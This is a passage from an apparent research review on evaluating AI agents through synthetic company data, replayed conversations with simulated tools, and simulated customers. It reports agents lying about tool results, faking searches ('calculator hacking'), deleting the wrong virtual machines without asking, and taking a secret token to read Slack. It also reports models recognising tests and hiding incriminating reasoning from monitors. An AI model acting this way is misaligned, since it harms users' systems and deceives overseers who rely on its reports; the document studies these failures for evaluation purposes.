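The program computes the answer key last, by running the full query on the finished tables. If the ordinary rows include another broken lamp from May, the key becomes 13. Further checks flag ties, questions that contain their own answers, and averages without a rounding tolerance. Claude Opus 4.5 lost marks on CORE-Bench because of the last of these faults. Some questions have no answer by design. For each, the model that designed the tables has to name the missing column, and a program confirms that it is missing.

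An answer computed this way can't disagree with the data, which is an advantage over BIRD's hand-written keys. It can still answer the wrong question if a programmer misunderstood a business term. Era's questions include definitions and tie-breaking rules to limit that risk, though colleagues at a real company seldom explain so much when they ask for something.

### What nine models scored

Gruenbaum and colleagues tested nine models on one small financial-technology company with 40 customers and 240 support tickets. Each model answered 33 questions three times, using simulators of Salesforce, Zendesk and Gong. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 76.8% correct and GPT-5.4 mini did worst with 42.4%.

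The ranking between those two is mostly uncertain. Each of the 33 questions is worth three percentage points, and repeated runs don't add new questions. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.8 runs from 61.6% to 90.9%. Nine models make 36 pairs, and only three pairs differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons. In all three, a stronger model beat GPT-5.4 mini. Generating another company would not settle the order, because its questions would come from the same templates. More templates would help, but people have to write them.

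The scores also depended on how the agents worked. They had at most 40 tool calls per question and could not run code, so they had to read long lists page by page and do the arithmetic themselves. The models correctly answered 92.6% of questions that just required picking out records that met a condition, but only 3.7% of those in which each lookup depended on the one before.

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, compared agents with and without code on 27 new questions about a larger company. GPT-6 Astra answered 8 correctly without code and 24 with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 1 to 22, so the seemingly hard test had mostly measured whether an agent could write a script. The four strongest models all scored between 22 and 25 with code, too close to rank on one run per question.

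The researchers responded with questions whose answers depend on a fact that appears in neither the question nor any document. One asks what service credit a customer named Dovewood Analytics is owed. The contract in Salesforce shows zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for every month of the contract in which the customer had opened an urgent ticket, up to 15. Zendesk has urgent tickets from four months, which would make 20 points, so the cap applies. The credit starts in December 2023, the first such month, and runs until the contract ends in September 2024. An agent must therefore answer 15%, December 2023 and ten months, with all three correct.

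This was much harder. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 without code, got 18 of 24 attempts right, and four of the six models got no more than 6. On two questions that required choosing between similar records, such as which of several renewal offers a customer had signed, the agents succeeded only once in 72 attempts. The researchers did not measure how many of these questions a new employee with the same access would get right.

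The follow-up also shows that a new seed changes only some details of a test. When the researchers changed the seed from 42 to 43, the program chose another customer, Swinburn Holdings, and the length of the credit became 13 months. The percentage, the starting month and the wording of the salesperson's promise stayed the same. The promise is the last remark on an otherwise unrelated call, so a model that had seen one such company could learn to look for it. Another weakness is that the company has records for only 40 employees, although Era's size scale labels it as having 1,000.

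### Scoring realism without a real company

Eon's engineers based Era on 13 targets, which are statistics about what business data normally looks like. Seven come from industry statistics and experience, three describe only the shape of a distribution, such as a few customers having most of the deals, and three are estimates with no source. The generator follows these targets when it draws values, so about 8% of support tickets are urgent, for example, and 78% of events fall within local business hours. Researchers usually judge synthetic records by comparing them with the real dataset that a generator learned to imitate, but Era imitates no particular dataset.

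A scorecard then runs 28 checks on each company and scores it out of 100. The checks look at single fields, relationships between fields, timing, the spread of activity across customers, and text. One tests whether larger customers tend to have larger deals. A separate program, the detector, searches for signs of automatic generation, such as employees named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, timestamps at equal intervals, or the same number of tickets for every customer.

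Eon's engineers built the scorecard and detector first, then repeatedly fixed whatever scored worst. In one large fictional company, the generator had made 74,167 lines of recorded conversation from 42 fixed sentences. After the changes, the company had 19,794 different lines, though the most common one still appeared 631 times. Across 23 companies, the share of records that the detector flagged fell from 55.2% to zero.

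The two papers on Era's design give different scores for this work, and neither explains the difference. Gruenbaum and colleagues report a rise in the mean score from 61.8 to 97.0 in the benchmark paper and from 60.3 to 99.1 in the generator paper. The benchmark paper gives the score after five rounds of changes and adds that later rounds reached 98.6, so the higher final score in the generator paper probably reflects further work on the generator. That does not account for the lower starting score. The detector flagged 55.2% of the old records in both papers, which suggests that the old records were the same and that the scorecard had changed. Scores from the two papers should not be compared with each other.

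A bigger problem is that the engineers evaluated their own generator. *Timestamps land when people are at work*, from Eon, acknowledges that the generator and the scorecard use the same table of targets. If Eon is wrong about how many tickets are urgent, the generated data will contain the same error and still score well. The engineers also test each change on a seed they never used during development, where the lowest-scoring company received 91. This guards against tuning the generator to particular companies but cannot reveal a wrong target. The detector has a similar weakness, since the engineers removed the signs it looks for and have not calibrated it on a large body of real company records.

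Many of the scores are also based on only some of the checks, because small companies have too little data for several of them and the scorecard skips those. Of the 23 revised companies, five had enough data for the single-field checks, seven for the relationship checks and four for the checks on the spread of activity. So at least seven companies, and perhaps as many as 16, were scored on timing and text alone.

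Two checks on the companies' own databases depend less on Eon's view of what is normal. In one, a program shuffles each column of a table separately, which keeps all the values but breaks any links between columns, such as the link between a customer's size and its spending. A classifier then tries to tell the original rows from the shuffled ones. If it can't, the original table had no such links.

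The other check compares the true number of rows that match a query with an estimate that assumes the columns are unrelated and their values evenly spread. The result is

q = max(estimate, true number) / min(estimate, true number)

Suppose the lamp shop has 10,000 refunds, five equally common products and ten months of data. The estimate for lamp refunds in May is 10,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 200. If a faulty batch of lamps pushed the true number to 800, q is 4. Real data often produces such large errors, and a table of independent random values would not. Both checks can show that a table has some structure, but not whether a real business would have the same structure.

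The text is the least realistic part. Era generates it by filling slots in templates, and Gruenbaum and colleagues concede that such text can't reproduce the range of style, ambiguity and error in human writing. Templates keep a ticket's subject consistent with its body, so the refund agent never has to handle a customer who complains about two orders in one ticket and gets both dates wrong.

Eon also has a commercial interest in high scores. It gives builders free access and invites companies that want a private deployment or more capacity to contact it. Neither paper on Era's design reports a test like the one by Huang and colleagues, who asked people who use such systems whether the records looked real. Such a test would be inexpensive and would not depend on Eon's targets.

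### Simulating the company's history

*SynthCorp*, the work of researchers at Google, describes a way to supply the history that frozen copies lack, such as which table replaced another. The generator, also named SynthCorp, simulates the events that create and change the data. The example is a coffee shop over 14 days:

1. A user describes the shop and asks for two difficulties, a table whose layout changes and business rules that appear only in documents. A language model proposes types of event. Daily sales are routine, while a menu upgrade and a new policy on staff drinks are disruptions. The user can edit the list.
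2. The language model turns each type of event into a short program made from twelve basic operations, which the researchers name primitives. Five of them use a language model to write something, such as a table layout or a memo. The others draw random values, insert rows, run queries, change a table, read documents, repeat steps or schedule an action.
3. A scheduler places the events on a virtual calendar, with the menu upgrade on Day 3 and the staff policy on Day 10. It has to put the upgrade while the shop is trading. If the upgrade came after Day 14, every sale would have the same layout and the difficulty would vanish.
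4. SynthCorp runs the calendar. On Day 3 it saves the old sales table as a frozen copy, adds a column for the customer's choice of milk to the live table, leaves that column empty for earlier sales and writes a memo about the new menu. From Day 10 the table shows staff drinks at $0, and a second memo states the policy.

The table and the memo give the same date for the menu upgrade because one event produced both. If a program had added the empty cells to a finished table, no document would explain them.

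Suppose someone asks the agent what share of drinks contained oat milk. At 100 drinks a day, the shop sells 1,400 in 14 days, but it recorded the milk choice for only 1,200 of them. If 300 of those had oat milk, the share is 25%, but an agent that divides by all 1,400 gets 21%. If the question is only about paid drinks, the agent also has to leave out the staff drinks.

While it runs, SynthCorp logs every operation and the reason for it, and the tested agents never see this log. Language models use the log to write a query that produces each answer, and several of them debate the query until they agree. A separate audit then checks the query against the log, for example to make sure it never reads a frozen copy.

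One task about a chain of coffee shops shows why the log matters. The task asked how many loyalty members held Bronze status on 21 August. Five days later, an event overwrote members' status in the main table. The first version of the answer key used the current table and gave 880. Claude Opus 5.5 made the same mistake in all 12 attempts. The models checking the key found the later change in the log and corrected the answer to 826. If the researchers had only checked whether a strong agent agreed with the key, they would have kept the wrong answer.

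The researchers generated seven sets of company data with 256 tasks. The largest set has about 1,400 tables and 1,400 documents and took almost 12 hours to produce. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54.6% of the tasks when it saw only the table layouts and 88.8% when it could also search the documents and run queries. More than half of its remaining failures were differences of format, such as returning a name where the answer key had an identifier, so a grader can evidently be too strict even when the stored answer is correct.

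Language models write far more of the company in SynthCorp than in Era, and they make mistakes. Across the seven datasets, the generated programs broke 12.7% of the links between columns, rows or tables that the event descriptions called for, for instance by drawing two related values independently. Some generated documents also contradict the tables. *SynthCorp* argues that the answers remain sound because the queries run on the finished data. This is true of the arithmetic, but an agent could still lose marks for trusting a memo that contradicts the tables.

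### How much the values matter

The Google researchers say that the values in their tables matter much less than the layouts, documents and business rules. They still compared a generated bank with the records of a real Czech bank from the 1990s, which SynthCorp had not been given. Weekend transactions made up 28.3% of the total in the generated bank and 29.1% in the real one, and the share of round amounts was also close. But a day's closing balance matched the previous balance plus the day's transactions in only 92.3% of cases in the generated bank, compared with 100% in the real one. In the largest coffee-shop dataset, 82% to 100% of each day's receipts from Day 8 onward have the time 06:00.

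The researchers' view is reasonable for an agent that has to find the right table among 1,400, because odd receipt times make little difference to that task. The refund agent depends much more on single values, such as a delivery date recorded as "00000000", and a generated shop contains such a value only if somebody thought to put it there. Targets and templates can cover any kinds of mess their makers know about, but no others, and Ma and colleagues face the same limit when they add faults to open data.

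Generated data can also contain real names. SynthCorp's music shop has 40 artists, and 23 of them appear in a real music catalogue. Singers' names in a product list are harmless, but they show that a language model may name real people when asked to invent them. Era's generator creates people with ordinary code, which at least prevents a model from adding memorized names to the customer list.

Eon itself tells users that a simulated company does not replace a staging system (a test copy of production) that holds real data. A shop that has its own records could use a simulated company to find an agent's obvious faults early and without risk to customers, but it would still need to test the agent on those records before letting it handle refunds.

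## Replaying real sessions with simulated tools

With copied or generated records, someone still has to decide what to ask the agent. A tester at the lamp shop would write tasks about broken lamps and expired vouchers, but might not think of the customer who asks for a refund halfway through a question about light bulbs. A replay uses requests that customers have already made. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call their version deployment simulation and use it to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release.

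They argue that the tests developers usually run before a release are a poor guide to how often a fault will appear among ordinary requests. Developers write these tests by hand, generate them, or pick real conversations in which earlier models went wrong. The tests show how a model handles difficult or dangerous requests, but they miss faults that nobody has thought of. A random sample of recent conversations contains the ordinary mix of requests, and developers can cover more situations by replaying more conversations instead of writing more tests.

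### How a replay works

Suppose the lamp shop wants to replace its agent's current model, Y, with a new model, X. Following the OpenAI method, it would take these steps:

1. The shop removes identifying details from its recent conversations with Y and picks customer messages from them at random.
2. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest, including Y's reply.
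3. X writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches X's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. A grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, then counts each known kind.
5. If the shop releases X, the same grader counts the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with X.

Say the grader finds 30 replies in 20,000 in which X tells a customer that it has issued a refund when it has not. The forecast is 150 per 100,000 replies. If the grader later finds 24 in 20,000 real replies, the actual rate is 120, and the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.25. Williams and colleagues define this as

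error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast)

so a forecast twice as high as the actual rate and one half as high both have an error of 2.

X writes only one reply per conversation, though that reply can include many tool calls. The customer never answers the reply, so the replay can't show how the conversation would have developed. The researchers also tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

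A replay, like the shop's log of past refunds, has no answer key. The graders look for faults visible in the transcript, such as a false claim about a refund, and do not check whether X calculates the correct $35.

### Forecasts and real rates

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concern misconduct, such as lying about the results of a tool call. For GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. Four of these forecasts show how much the quality varied:

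| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers compared the replays with OpenAI's usual test, which covers only harmful content and uses real prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. They looked at cases where the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the usual test.

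The gap is less impressive than it looks. Three of the usual test's six misses concern extremist content, where it recorded no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the score is 9 of 10 against the usual test's 7 of 10. If small changes count too, it is 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. A developer can't restrict the comparison to large changes in advance, because nobody knows which rates will change much until after the release.

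On average, the replays did not beat a simpler forecast that every rate would stay where it was with the previous model. They came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66). The team's main preregistered hypothesis was that the replays would win this comparison, and the data did not support it. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were closer for eight. Developers worried about a new model mainly want to know what has changed, and a forecast of no change can never warn them, so the replays have some value even without a better average score.

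Williams and colleagues improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out and registered new forecasts a day before anyone looked at the real rates. They report that after looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival forecasts, both of which had made the replays look better than they were.

The typical error over three releases was modest, with a median factor of 1.5 according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the research. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas a forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

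### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of such misses, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This kept the model and the requests the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors also appeared in this comparison. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect their replay software differed too much from the software behind ChatGPT, and have since changed it.

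The mix of requests also shifts over time. For a single model, the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than it did between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those weeks. Replaying the most recent conversations may therefore work better than sampling from a long period, though recent conversations can be seasonal. A shop's December conversations, for example, would be mostly about gifts.

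Later results suggest that the environment has improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, reports that replays of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations had a median error of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misconduct. Some of the misconduct errors were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, made by replaying GPT-5.4 conversations, but it could not check them fairly after the release because it had since changed the simulation. One of the method's main attractions is that anyone can later compare its forecasts with reality, but so far each round of improvement has made that comparison harder.

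The automated audit has had one success: it would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The researchers ran the audit only after the release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, and it is the only new kind of misconduct they know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

Rare faults are mostly out of reach. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in N replays is

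1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. Small companies can reliably find only much more common faults. With 10,000 past conversations, the lamp shop could be 95% sure of seeing a fault only if it occurred at least once in about 3,300 conversations.

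### The dilemma for agents

Most of these results concern chat, where the conversation contains nearly everything the model needs. An agent's next step also depends on the state of other systems. Suppose the shop replays a conversation from March in which the customer reports her broken lamp. The new model looks up the order, but the shop refunded it months ago and closed the ticket. To replay the conversation properly, the shop would have to restore every system to its state at that moment, which is even harder than making consistent copies of several systems' current state. It can't use the live systems either, because the new model might refund the customer a second time. Williams and colleagues point out that the harm they want to predict could then happen during the test.

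Their answer is to have a tool simulator respond in place of the real systems. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. All the sessions came from the part of the traffic for which OpenAI had a complete record of the code. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, GPT-5.5 replayed them, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools with the help of four aids:

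- The simulator can read the original session. If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it gets the same result, and a similar call gets a similar result. The simulator can also repeat faults such as a lost connection, which matters because models often misbehave after a tool fails unexpectedly.
- It has the code as it stood at the time, in a container, which is an isolated space for running programs. If a command needs no network or other outside system, the simulator can run it there and return the real output.
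- It can search a store of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which show what a given tool's responses normally look like.
- It has read-only access to network services, so it can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

The lamp shop could supply equivalents of all four. Instead of the code, it would need a snapshot of its databases from the time of each conversation, which few shops keep. Read-only access would help less, because the billing system now shows the lamp as refunded, which it wasn't when the customer wrote.

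Other research supports the view that a simulator needs to have seen the real tools at work. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared two ways of simulating 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, using 50 real calls, half of which had failed. The researchers worked out the state of the system before each call and loaded it into the simulator, so that both started from the same point. A simulator based only on the tools' documentation returned generic error messages. One based on the tools' observed behaviour returned the specific error codes and formats, and its responses were about three times as close to the real ones by two measures of text similarity. A refund agent that receives a vague "request failed" may try again, when the real billing system might have returned a "card expired" error.

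### What the discriminator test measures

To check the simulator's realism, Williams and colleagues showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the opening of a session and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. Without the four aids, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and their effects added up.

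A score near 50% means only that this judge could not tell the endings apart. The tool responses could still be wrong. If the simulated billing system confirms a refund that the real one would have refused, the confirmation still looks normal. The researchers also tuned the simulator and the judge against each other for eight rounds, and both were versions of GPT-5.4, so a different judge might notice more. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42% of the time when it had also produced the replay. The models being replayed had changed as well, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

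Coding may also be easier to simulate than customer service in one respect. A coding agent spends much of its time reading files and running programs, and the simulator can do both for real in the container. Almost everything a refund agent does involves the shop's databases, and without a snapshot of them the simulator would have to invent the responses.

Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own Codex sessions, its misconduct rates were about the same as in the real sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol provided a harder check. OpenAI predicted from the replays that it would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. In one real session, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped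 the programs running on them and deleted working files. The match between the prediction and the monitoring results is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from employees' use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction was not based only on an older model's traffic.

### When the new model takes another path

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path. This is a serious weakness, because a company tests a new model to find out what it does differently.

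If the old agent found the customer by her email address and the new one searches by postcode, the original session contains no response to that search. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) describes a simple simulator with this problem. It stores a table of tool calls and results that a language model wrote in advance, and checks whether the agent's call means the same as one in the table. If nothing matches, it returns a default response that ignores the context. In the lamp shop, the new agent might then tell the customer that she has no orders, and the grader would count that as the agent's error.

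A language model can make up a better response than a default one, but its later responses have to be consistent with it. If it confirms a $35 refund, the order, charge, voucher and ticket must all reflect that refund from then on. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test of simulators, cites earlier work in which language models predicted the effects of programs less accurately as the number of linked changes grew. If a simulator handled each call correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would complete only 58% of 27-call sessions without a mistake. Agents in PhysicianBench made an average of 27 calls per task.

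Simulating tools need not change a test's results much. *Gecko* (2026) had a language model judge whether agents had completed their tasks. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successful attempts with real tools and 91.3% with simulated tools. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases. The simulated responses therefore led the judge to mark more successful attempts as failures, but not to miss more actual failures.

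Simulated writes also make grading harder. When a simulator reports that a refund has gone through, no database has changed, so the grader has no final state to inspect and would miss an error like the duplicate purchase that Banerjee and colleagues caught.

### Whether the model notices

Developers worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, because a model that notices may behave differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete chat sessions and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.38% it reported for real conversations. For traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. When the model mistook a real conversation for a test, it was often because the user was trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Obvious signs, such as exam-style questions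 or a request to produce a file named "solution.py", seem to have made the traditional tests easy to recognize.

In that experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own ChatGPT conversations, and no language model made up tool responses as the Codex simulator does. Results for agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol replayed the same 54,218 Codex tasks with simulated tools. Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the sessions and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Newer models may be more likely to voice suspicions that they are being tested, or the simulated tools may have revealed the simulation, and these figures don't show which.

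OpenAI prefers to rely on the judge, which mistook Astra's simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the model whose behaviour might change is the one being tested, not the judge. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* more cautiously acknowledges that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task comes from real use, and that newer models are getting better at spotting them.

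Astra received 34 flags for severe misconduct, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged session, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Voiced awareness does not explain the difference between the models, because Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol when OpenAI left out every session in which either model voiced it. But OpenAI identifies misconduct by examining a model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the improvement may only be misconduct that is harder to detect.

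### Public conversations in place of private logs

Replay requires logs, and AI developers hold most of the logs of people talking to AI models. To test whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. WildChat's makers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, and the users explicitly agreed to have their conversations published without identifying details.

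The average error of the forecasts was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful for conversations that are two to three years old, but far from reliable. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post by two of the same researchers, reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is enough to separate common faults from rare ones.

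Outsiders usually can't see a model's written reasoning either, so the researchers repeated the grading without it. The average error for misconduct rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could have been due to chance.

Using WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for six faults that involve tools or longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, than for the other faults. Two thirds of the conversations they used contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Nobody in WildChat asks an agent to look up an order, so the lamp shop could use it to compare models' general conduct but not their handling of refunds.

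The public data does allow comparisons between companies, which can't share private logs with each other. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. The researchers note that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models, and that both methods may largely be measuring ordinary quality. The second possibility would explain why such different tests agree so closely.

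### Whose conversations, and with whose permission

Even OpenAI replays only part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments and everything sent through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. A shop's refund agent would typically run through the API, so the ChatGPT forecasts describe a different kind of use. The Codex results come from OpenAI's own employees, and OpenAI warns that they don't directly measure safety in customer use.

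A company that runs its own agent has the right logs, and for this purpose they are better than anything OpenAI could offer. But they only cover requests customers made to the old agent. If the shop lets its new agent change delivery addresses for the first time, no past conversation includes that task, and customers who know about the new option will start asking for different things.

Permission is a harder problem for the shop than it was for WildChat, whose users knew that strangers would read what they typed. A customer who writes to the support desk about a broken lamp expects the shop to use her message to deal with the lamp. The shop can remove her name before replaying the message, but de-identified text can still reveal who wrote it. The replay also sends that text to a new model, a tool simulator and a grader, each of which may run on another company's computers.

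## Whether test results carry over to real use

The lamp shop could test its refund agent on a masked copy of its records, data from an invented company or replayed conversations. The owner wants to know whether an agent that does well on these tests will also do well with actual customers.

### Looking real and giving the same result

Most measures of realism, such as Era's scorecard and OpenAI's judge, check how closely a stand-in resembles the real thing. Researchers who study measurement call this resemblance face validity. Predictive validity is whether a measurement predicts the outcomes it should, as *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) explains.

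Test data can look real without predicting an agent's results on production records, or predict them without looking real. An invented shop could have natural-sounding customers and plausible sales, but if it had no delivery dates like "00000000", tests on it would overrate an agent that misreads them. A shop whose customers were named Customer 1 to Customer 500 would be obviously fake, yet it might predict the agent's results well if it had the same awkward refunds as the real one.

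Borrowing from robotics, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the gap between the two settings as

G = ψₛ − ψᵣ

where ψₛ is an agent's score in simulation and ψᵣ is its score on the same measure in real use. They trace the gap to four sources: what the agent observes, the actions it can take, how the environment responds, and how the result is scored. For the refund agent, these are the customer's message and the records, the tools, the behaviour of the billing system when the agent calls it, and the grader.

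### A hundred tasks run twice

Suppose the shop could run the same 100 refund tasks in the stand-in and in the real system, with these results:

| | Passes in the real system | Fails in the real system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in the stand-in | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Fails in the stand-in | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The agent passed 80 tasks in the stand-in but only 58 of those in the real system. The other 22 might involve odd dates or customers who left out their order number. The agent also passed seven real tasks that it had failed in the stand-in, perhaps because the test billing tool rejected masked card numbers. Its real score is therefore 65, and G, the difference between the two scores, is 15 points. The results differ on 29 tasks, but the seven extra passes offset some of the 22 failures.

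Suppose another agent passes 74 tasks in the stand-in and 70 in the real system. The shop would choose the first agent, which passes 80 in the stand-in but only 65 in the real system. An agent's real lead is its lead in the stand-in minus the difference between the two agents' gaps, which here is 6 − (15 − 4) = −5. If the stand-in instead overstated every agent's score by 15 points, the ranking would still be right. The shop could then rely on the stand-in to choose between agents, but not to decide whether the better one was ready for release.

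Some of the 29 disagreements would probably appear even if the agent ran twice in the same environment. The shop can estimate how many by repeating the test in the stand-in. It also needs a fair number of tasks, because with 100 tasks the 95% interval for the 15-point gap runs from about 5 to 25 points, and a five-point difference between two agents could easily be due to chance.

### People in place of simulated customers

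Researchers have checked simulated customers more carefully than any other part of the stand-in. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups covered the full set. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

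The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose simulators gave a higher rate, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were easier to serve, as they tended to give a name, email address and order number in the opening message, where a person might write only that she needs help with a return. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of their turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and were more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

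More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. When the researchers used their findings to write a more lifelike persona for GPT-5 mini, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The trial covered only 50 tasks, so it shows that the problem is difficult, but not that prompting can never solve it.

The study's participants were paid to act as customers, and someone who has really lost $35 may be less patient. The participants also rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures. This doesn't necessarily mean the grader was wrong, because a customer can't see whether the agent has altered the wrong record.

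Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks by how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with simulated users. They took three tasks at each level from 0% to 100%, so the simulated rate averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the rates at each level differed by an average of 15.1 points. The overall rates were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated users, and 39% of the time on tasks at the 60% level. Some of these differences would occur even with a perfect simulator, because an agent can fail a task five times in a row by chance.

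Simulated users also matched some groups of customers better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The simulated users' error was 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for Standard American English. A shop that tested only with simulated customers would not learn that its agent served some real customers much worse.

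Results also vary with the model that simulates the user. Over all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. In *GAUGE* (2026), changing the simulated user from a Claude Sonnet model to GPT-5.4 lowered the mean score from 0.32 to 0.21, with the agents and tasks unchanged. A score from one simulator therefore can't be taken as the agent's success rate with real customers.

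Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, started from 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things such as web apps and games. They gave each simulated user a profile of the original person and that person's opening message, then had it work with a new agent. They first planted ten kinds of fault in the simulated users, such as abandoning the person's goal or approving broken work, to test whether existing quality checks would detect them. Three earlier sets of checks each caught five or six of the ten, and all three missed simulated users who favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' ranking. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, which is less surprising because they had designed both the faults and the checks.

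They then compared six simulators. The simulator that behaved most like the real users did not produce the ranking of agents closest to the reference ranking. This is direct evidence that, at least for simulated people, looking real and giving the same result are separate properties.

### Different requests and stricter graders

Studies of coding agents have varied other parts of the test. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) rewrote the descriptions of 381 tasks from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bug reports and their fixes, to resemble what people type to coding agents. They left the code and the correct fix unchanged. Of the real requests they examined, 88% stated little more than the problem, compared with 7% of the benchmark's descriptions.

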